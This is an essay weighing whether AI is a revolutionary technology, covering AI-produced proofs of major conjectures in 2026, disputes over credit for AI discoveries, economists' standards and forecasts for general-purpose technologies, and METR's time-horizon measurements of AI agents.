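On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems like setting a large group of clocks to satisfy a list of rules, such as that clock A must be four hours ahead of clock B. If some setting satisfies every rule, you can find it by setting one clock and using the rules to set the others. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that if some setting satisfies only 99 percent of the rules, and the clocks have enough hours, then even finding a setting that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

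The conjecture mattered because it implies limits on what computers can do on other problems. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 88 percent of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the messages she sent him on the night of the release (Aaronson, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026)). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but she saw that the proof introduces a completely new code, which she called "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing down a solution with enough redundancy that someone who reads only a few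 symbols can tell whether the whole is probably genuine.

By the end of October she was describing the invention as "Hadamard with a noise test", linking it to the Hadamard code, a standard tool in her field. In November she gave a three-hour public lecture. According to Aaronson (*More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026), she explained exactly where earlier attempts with two standard codes had got stuck and how the new code avoids their limitations, but she did not reach the final part of the analysis.

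Her lecture is better evidence of a new idea than her first reaction. A strange proof can astonish even an outsider, but explaining what it does differently requires knowing where earlier attempts failed. She had little reason to flatter a model that had reached a central goal of her career before she did, although its proof vindicated her belief that the conjecture was true. By her account, the model contributed more here than in the unit distance case, which involved no genuinely new techniques according to the Ars Technica article.

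People did little to steer the model. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), it mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours of computing for each solution it found. The prompt told it to solve the problem even if the problem was "open". OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly 10 percent. This answers part of Wood's complaint, because for once outsiders know how many attempts lie behind the successes.

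The release also showed the value of checking proofs by computer. Many of its 722 manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Three manuscripts were soon removed from the collection, and none of them had a Lean version.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8 percent of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a way to estimate how many there are below any given number. The error in the estimate depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which would keep the error about as small as it can be.

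Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November, along with a more general version. Nobody disputed the problem's importance, since mathematicians had pursued it for 167 years and many other theorems assume the hypothesis is true. The other three standards were harder to apply.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another is not circular. A small core of Lean, the kernel, applies fixed rules of logic to each step, without the guesswork of a language model. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

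On the day of the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned that a checker can still confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers looked for this problem and confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis and adds no unproven assumptions. Within a day, mathematicians knew that the proof was correct but did not know what its argument was. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, called this situation ridiculous in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

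Nobody can yet tell how new the new proof's ideas are. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That expectation may be wrong, since researchers who took apart OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. Jonathan Keating of Oxford's first impression is that the new proof uses completely different ingredients, but Maynard says it is too early to tell whether it builds new theory or mostly uses existing techniques.

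Some specialists regard a proof that nobody understands as unfinished. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called releasing such a proof "frankly completely outrageous." Conrad is not neutral, since he supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who released a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, the same day. If Masullo's proof holds up, people could have settled the question without AI at about the same time, and Claude's proof would be weaker evidence of what only AI can do, though no less correct.

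Alpöge's contribution is hard to measure. He worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the solution, has not decided whether to pay him. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

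### Computer-checked versions of known proofs

Two other proofs from this autumn took enormous amounts of Lean code or similar work but answered no open question. Fermat's Last Theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

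These projects took a great deal of work, and they make mathematics more reliable. They also show that AI agents can keep a huge project consistent for weeks. But the published proofs had already supplied most of what Gowers would call hints. The agents started with the theorems and most of the argument, though they still had to fill in many steps that human authors had left out as obvious. Someone who judged by the amount of verified code could easily rank this work above the Jacobian counterexample, which fits in three lines.

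### The enzyme dispute

In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as objecting that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

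Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents through training or through the biology team reading the transcripts. The Copenhagen team may still have been first, but an independent rediscovery would be good evidence of what the agents can do. The reply does not address Mestre's point about guidance, though. If a biologist told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for and where, the most valuable part of the discovery may have been human. Reading the agents' full instructions would settle much of this.

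Mathematicians had a similar argument that month over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that a mathematician who was working on a rival solution with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but stressed that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. A valid proof settles the mathematical question regardless of who deserves the credit, but the biologists' question remained open because, as of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

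### Exams, open problems and the 1911 test

If a problem really is open, its solution cannot be in a model's training data, as the answers to Gates's biology exam could have been. The episode of October 2025 shows why it is worth checking that the problem is open. Solving such a problem also shows that the model did something nobody in the field had managed, whereas a top grade in biology shows that it matches good students.

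Exams measure reliability better than open problems do, because an exam score counts failures as well as successes. Companies usually announce only the open problems their models solve, though the October release was a rare exception. A success rate of 10 percent would be very poor on an exam but extraordinary on problems that whole communities had failed to solve. Specialists are also judging importance to their own field. Aaronson thought the day of the October release was one of the biggest in mathematical history, but he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

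Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI system can make a real discovery. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). Examiners could check its answer against Einstein's theory, which the system could not have read.

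Much of the raw material existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had worked out how to do calculus on curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody had proposed that matter curves space and time, and that this curvature is gravity. If a system arrived at this idea, the examiners could check whether its equations gave the right figures for the shift in Mercury's orbit and for the bending of starlight near the sun, which astronomers did not measure until 1919.

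An exam cannot show whether a system can come up with a new theory, because the examiner has already chosen the concepts and the questions. Most of this year's mathematical results don't show this either, because people had stated the conjectures precisely before AI settled them. Buzzard and Maynard want to know whether the Riemann proof does.

The test would be hard to run fairly. A later editor's footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could the instructions. Asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity is reasonable, because physicists were already looking for one in 1911, but mentioning curved space would reveal the central idea. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail because it had too little training text.

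## The view that only economic and social effects make a technology revolutionary

Many economists and historians would say that a technology is revolutionary only if it changes what people produce, how they work or how they live. In their view, nobody can be sure of such changes until they have happened, so even this year's mathematical proofs don't yet show whether AI is revolutionary.

This standard works well when demonstrations are misleading. The Segway excited investors but changed very little. A shipping container is a steel box, and a demonstration of one would not have been impressive, but containers cut the cost of loading a cargo ship from almost $6 a ton in 1956 to about 16 cents, and made it cheap to manufacture goods on one continent and sell them on another. The drawback of the standard is that a technology's effects take a long time to appear, so economists have looked for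 traits that distinguish revolutionary technologies before all their effects are visible.

### General-purpose technologies

The best-known list of traits comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose 1995 paper established the idea of a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) summarizes the three criteria: many industries can use the technology, it keeps getting better or cheaper, and it makes invention more rewarding in the industries that use it. Computer chips meet all three. A faster chip makes it worthwhile to design a better phone, and phone sales pay for research on the next chip. This mutual dependence can also hold a technology back, because phone makers may wait for better chips while chip makers wait for customers.

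Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed four tests in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. The technology must be recognisable as a single thing throughout its life. It must start with much room for improvement and end up in use across the economy. It must have many different uses, and it must have many spillovers, meaning that it changes activities well beyond its own industry. They found 24 technologies in history that pass. Their list runs from the domestication of plants and animals through writing, printing, the steam engine and electricity to the computer and the internet, and includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system. It also includes nanotechnology, which they expected to qualify during this century and which is still far less widespread than electricity.

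Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, later described six characteristics of general-purpose technologies. One is that the technology has no close substitute. Electricity qualifies because most modern equipment would not run without it. The economic historian Alexander Field had offered the felt-tip pen as an example of a general-purpose invention that hardly matters, but this criterion rules it out because people can use a pencil instead.

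They also want economists to define these technologies by their technical traits, not by their effect on growth. If a technology counted as general-purpose only when productivity rose, the claim that such technologies raise productivity would be true by definition. But another of their six characteristics is that the technology enables other technologies that transform society, so the definition still depends on some effects. A technology acquires these traits gradually. In their judgement, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but people can reasonably disagree about when it began to qualify.

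### Revolutions and new methods of invention

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez reserves the word "revolution" for a cluster of related technologies and industries that transforms the whole economy. She counts five, which began with the mechanised cotton mill in 1771, the steam railway in 1829, cheap steel and electricity in 1875, the mass-produced car in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. Each lasts about half a century. Investors pour money into the new industries, a crash usually follows, and the technology then spreads through the rest of the economy as laws, habits and institutions adjust.

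Perez dates the railway age from a demonstration, the 1829 trials in which the locomotive *Rocket* beat its rivals. A single event can therefore mark the start of a revolution, but she picked this one with more than 170 years of hindsight. In her 2024 essay *What Is AI's Place in History?*, she treated AI as a further stage of the computer revolution rather than the start of a sixth technological revolution.

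The most demanding standard is transformative AI, which means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Before the industrial revolution, the world economy took several centuries to double in size, and it now doubles about every 25 years. A comparable change would make today's growth look as slow as pre-industrial growth looks now. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed in 2022 that AI be called "transformative" if its effects were on the scale of electricity's, and "radically transformative" if they matched those of the industrial revolution.

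A technology can also matter because it changes how people invent. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid maize as the invention of a method of inventing. Crossing inbred lines gave breeders a procedure for developing a suitable seed for each region, rather than one superior seed for the whole country. Vannuccini and Prytkova think AI is closer to this than to a general-purpose technology, because AI itself searches for useful combinations of knowledge, whereas electricity only made it more rewarding for people to search.

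The table applies these standards to four technologies. Several entries are judgements that a specialist could dispute.

| Standard | Electricity | Internet | Graphical interface | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use across the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever people use computers | Many uses, but often shallow |
| Keeps improving | Yes, for decades | Yes | Slowly since the 1990s | Yes, very fast |
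| Prompts inventions elsewhere | Yes, including the computer | Yes, including social media | Mostly in software | Yes, including drug discovery |
| Has no close substitute | None for most uses | Few | Typed commands | Often human labour |
| On the 2005 list of 24 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Place among Perez's revolutions | Part of the one from 1875 | Part of the one from 1971 | Part of the one from 1971 | Part of the one from 1971, according to Perez |
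| As large as the industrial revolution | Not by itself | No | No | Not yet |
| Changes how people invent | Indirectly | Partly, by spreading knowledge | Hardly | Yes, in mathematics and software |

The graphical interface does worst by this standard, although it was the first of the two demonstrations that Gates found revolutionary. Economists would credit most of its effects to the computer. But computers would have spread more slowly if everyone had needed to learn typed commands, so an invention that is not itself a general-purpose technology can help one reach most people sooner. ChatGPT may have done something similar for language models, which had existed for years before anyone could simply talk to one on a website.

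### Whether AI already qualifies

*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a June 2025 paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviews theory and early evidence on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It concludes that generative AI appears to show all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's traits. The paper is more cautious about productivity gains, which it says may take time and should come notably from the inventions that AI prompts in other industries. So a technology can qualify as general purpose long before anyone sees its effect on growth.

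Vannuccini and Prytkova had come to the opposite conclusion four years earlier. They borrowed a distinction from Bekar and colleagues between a technology that has many uses and one that is widely used. AI had many uses, but in 2019 AI-related jobs made up no more than 2.4 percent of job advertisements in any American industry, and only 0.1 percent in construction. In a government survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 percent of more than four million firms were using or testing machine learning. They also cited later work by Bresnahan, who found that AI had become important mainly in online retail and marketing, mostly at a few very large companies.

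That evidence is from before ChatGPT and no longer describes AI. About 70 percent of firms reported at least some productivity gains in the November survey that NPR summarised. Vannuccini and Prytkova also wrote that each AI system was tied to one task. That was largely true in 2021, but a single language model can now draft a contract and then debug a program.

Two of their other arguments do not depend on the date. The first is that AI has close substitutes, since companies could return to older software or to people and the economy would go on working. This is true, but it was also true of electricity in 1900, when a factory owner could still go back to steam. A technology becomes hard to replace only after people have built many other things around it.

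Vannuccini and Prytkova's better argument is that AI is a system rather than a single technology. It needs algorithms, chips and data, and users often need all three to improve together. A self-driving car, for example, needs both more accurate software and chips that do not drain its battery. They therefore compare AI to infrastructure such as the internet. If they are right, a better model does not lead directly to wider use, because a shortage of chips or a dispute over medical data can delay the whole system. But they are arguing about which label fits AI best, and they agree that AI could transform the economy.

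### Why the effects arrive late

Electricity is the standard example of slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into use). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

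A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed the machines that needed the most power near the engine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but not much else.

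The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required a new factory and managers who knew how to design it, so many owners waited until their old factory wore out. Productivity in American manufacturing finally grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. A company that gives its staff a chatbot today but changes nothing else is similar to a factory owner who adopted electric power but kept the old drive shafts.

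Official productivity figures can even get worse at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the redesign is valuable. The next year all 100 work in production again and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, but the new method is only 20 percent more productive than the old one. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

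The J-curve makes it too easy to excuse a disappointing technology, because productivity would have fallen by the same 10 percent in the first year even if the redesign had been useless. Bekar and colleagues note that only the early theories of general-purpose technologies predicted a slowdown followed by a surge, and that newer ones require neither. Weak productivity figures in the first years are therefore poor evidence in either direction. Whether firms are retraining staff and rebuilding how they work is more informative, since they don't make such investments in a technology they are merely trying out.

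### AI as normal technology

The strongest current version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It bases its argument on the history of how technologies spread. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and it rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species, a superintelligent entity outside human control. The word "normal" is confusing, so five months later Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

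Their argument separates stages that discussions of AI often merge. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* list four. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Early adopters use the product, for example to build simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts to what has become possible, such as software tailored to each individual. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, makes a similar division using an example from legal practice. A new model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

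Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. A model can improve for a year while the legal research tool built on it still cites court cases that don't exist, so lawyers will not rely on it. If they later come to rely on it, clients may not benefit, because opposing firms that can draft documents twice as fast may write twice as many.

Counts of users can also make diffusion look faster than it is, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. People surely use it more now, but the number of users is still a poor measure of its effect on the economy.

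Narayanan said in an interview with Yascha Mounk this year that AI may transform mental work as earlier industrial revolutions transformed physical work (Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). He expects this to take decades, not months or years. Mounk objected that anything on the scale of electricity sounds fairly abnormal. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but the important disagreement is about timing. If Narayanan is right, AI can meet every definition of a general-purpose technology and still leave workers and governments time to adjust.

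The thesis has become more explicitly conditional in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but still think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities will. Their new research organisation will study both recursive self-improvement and diffusion.

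These revisions make the view more plausible but harder to refute. If AI transformed the economy in five years, Narayanan could say that the discontinuity he mentioned had occurred. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes such a discontinuity harder to dismiss as unlikely. The view would be easier to test if it included a numerical forecast, such as the share of working hours that AI will have taken over by 2030 if no discontinuity occurs.

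### Gates's case for a faster transition

In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) argues that the historical comparison fails. His example is the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread because people had to buy a machine, learn how it worked, and wait for someone to write the programs they needed. AI, by contrast, runs on devices that people already own. As Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era* summarises the point, they can use it in ordinary language without special computer skills.

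Gates also thinks this transition will affect workers differently from Americans' move from farms to offices. That move took generations, and the new jobs needed human thinking, which AI can replace. He expects AI to affect law, customer service, software and manufacturing within about a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI*.

Easy access removes only part of the delay, as it did with electric motors. Gates responds that once one company adopts AI and uses the savings to cut its prices, its rivals will feel enormous pressure to follow, and that start-ups will adopt AI if established firms do not. The history of electricity partly supports him, because owners who were already building new factories found it easiest to use the new layout. A start-up that sells accounting or translation can organize its work around AI without a new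 building.

Competition has less effect where customers can't easily switch or where the law requires a human to take responsibility. A hospital, for example, can't undercut its rivals by dismissing its surgeons. Gates expects the biggest change for workers when AI can do a job with virtually no errors, because companies could then stop paying people to check its work. AI agents still fail at many paid freelance projects. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* objects that his forecast also assumes that robots will extend AI to physical work and that there will be no coordinated slowdown. If these assumptions are wrong, parts of the transition will take longer, though office work could still change quickly without robots.

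Gates is closer to Narayanan than their language suggests. El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder* reports that he estimated in an October interview that the transition could last about 20 years. That is as long as the personal computer took, and Narayanan also expects a transition lasting decades. They disagree mainly about the early effects. Gates warned of significant harm to jobs and digital security within two or three years, whereas Narayanan expects the many steps between a capable model and a changed workplace to slow the early effects too.

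Gates thinks the institutions that could manage the transition will take years to build, which gives governments a good reason to prepare even if he is wrong about how fast it will happen. Economic and social effects may be the best standard for judging whether a technology was revolutionary, but a government that waited for unemployment figures to prove that AI is revolutionary would start building those institutions too late.

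### Acemoglu's estimate and newer assumptions

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from more labour or capital. His formula multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected a tenth of all tasks and made them 20 percent cheaper, the economy could produce the same output for about 2 percent less.

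Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by what they cost employers. He then used a study of image recognition, which found that automation would pay off within ten years for only 23 percent of the tasks it could handle, to get 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested average labour savings of 27 percent. Labour makes up a little more than half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested AI on easy-to-learn tasks.

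Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, place Acemoglu's estimate at the sceptical end of the research. They also cite Aghion and Bunel, who assumed that AI would work with other software and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from their inputs. The table starts from Acemoglu's figures and changes them one at a time, keeping each change.

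| Assumptions | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those worth automating | Saving on total cost | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.07 points |
| AI can use other software | 50% | 23% | 15% | 0.17 points |
| Automation pays off more often | 50% | 50% | 15% | 0.38 points |
| Savings double | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.75 points |

The 50 percent figure, from the same research that Acemoglu used, is a rough estimate of the share of all tasks that AI could speed up once developers had built software around the models. That was a forecast in 2024, but agents now operate ordinary computer programs.

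The other two changes are assumptions. Image recognition often required an expensive custom system for each workplace. A general model needs less customization, so more tasks should be worth automating, but the figure of fifty percent is a guess. Savings could double if agents did whole jobs instead of helping people with them, but could stay low if someone had to check all their work.

With these inputs, the estimate rises more than tenfold. Better models alone add only 0.1 points a year, by widening the range of tasks. The rest of the increase depends on how many firms find automation worthwhile and how much they save, which tests of a model's abilities don't measure.

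Even the highest figure in the table would not amount to an industrial revolution. Karger and colleagues note that the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But Acemoglu's formula counts savings on tasks people already do, so it leaves out most of what AI might add through new products and faster research. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas. If it does, growth keeps accelerating in some theoretical models, because more output funds more research and more research raises output. The slowest necessary step could still limit progress, as when an AI system designs a drug in a day but the clinical trial takes years.

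### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but nobody had to be using it yet.

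On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They therefore thought substantial progress was more likely than not, but they forecast close to ordinary growth for the American economy. It grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and the median economist expected 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Total factor productivity had been growing by about 1.0 percent a year, and the economists expected that to rise to 1.2 percent by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050.

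A forecast of steady 2.5 percent growth already includes some benefit from AI, because an ageing population and lower immigration will slow growth, and most official forecasts for the late 2020s are close to 2 percent. When the economists explained their answers, they most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, and compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips.

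Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if the rapid scenario came true, and the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. That extra percentage point would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent, and AI would account for roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

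The economists expected machines able to outperform people at most tasks to raise growth only to the level of a good decade in the twentieth century, which is surprising. Their best defence is that output depends on the things AI cannot speed up, and that no advanced economy has sustained growth of 10 percent or more. But their historical examples are all technologies that left most of the thinking to people, and Gates says the comparison fails for that reason. In the same rapid scenario, AI specialists expected growth of 5.3 percent, and some expected well over 10 percent. The economists were also unsure, and their typical range, meant to contain the true figure with 80 percent probability, ran from 1 to 7 percent.

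Most respondents also answered before this year's largest advances, since the survey closed almost three months before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. They might now consider the rapid scenario more likely, but even if they were certain of it, the economists' median growth forecast would rise by only one percentage point.

Evidence from the labour market does not yet show who is right. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so it may have had another cause. AI's effect would be even harder to detect in national growth figures. One year of 4 percent growth would raise a five-year average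 of 2.4 percent by only about 0.3 points, and a tax cut or a building boom could raise it by as much.

Better measurements of AI capabilities would resolve little of this disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. Nearly all of the variance would remain if respondents agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030, because they disagree about how such systems would affect the economy.

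## The view that pace should be read from measured trends

Researchers can already measure how fast AI improves, which is a narrower question than what effects it will have. Epoch AI and METR, which do much of this work, judge the pace by several years of test results, not by how impressive the latest model seems. Some senior researchers at the AI companies take a similar view. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both published internal measurements of how their companies' models have improved.

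Trends rest on much more evidence than impressions do. Gates judged GPT-4 from one evening, whereas a trend can draw on hundreds of tasks and dozens of models. The tasks and scoring rules also exist before the next model does, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that everyone had expected a result. Other people can check the work too. METR publishes its code and data, so anyone who disagrees with its trend line can fit a different one.

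Long trends are hard to measure because tests don't stay useful for long. A test that challenges this year's models would have given every 2019 model a score of about zero, and a test that suited those older models is now useless. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a chart of benchmark scores therefore contains many short lines, which measure different things and can't be joined into one long trend. METR avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes a person. Epoch AI does so by estimating how hard each test is from the scores of models that took several tests.

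### How METR measures the time horizon

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because AI agents seem to fail more often because they can't string many actions together than because they lack the skill for a single step.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people average about five years of experience, generally get the same instructions as the AI, and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long.

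METR then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has an even chance at a two-hour task, a 67 percent chance at a one-hour task and an 80 percent chance at a half-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. At four hours it succeeds one time in three. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two. That is what it means to fit success against the logarithm of task length.

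Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so the step from one hour to two is as high as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

Small differences in the doubling time soon lead to large differences in the horizon. If the best model has a horizon of two hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, after 21 months it reaches 16 hours, or two working days. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 76 hours in the same period, or almost two working weeks.

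A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

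### The latest horizons and what they leave out

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows some of the results and the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate appears in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and its interval appears in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Interval |
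|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
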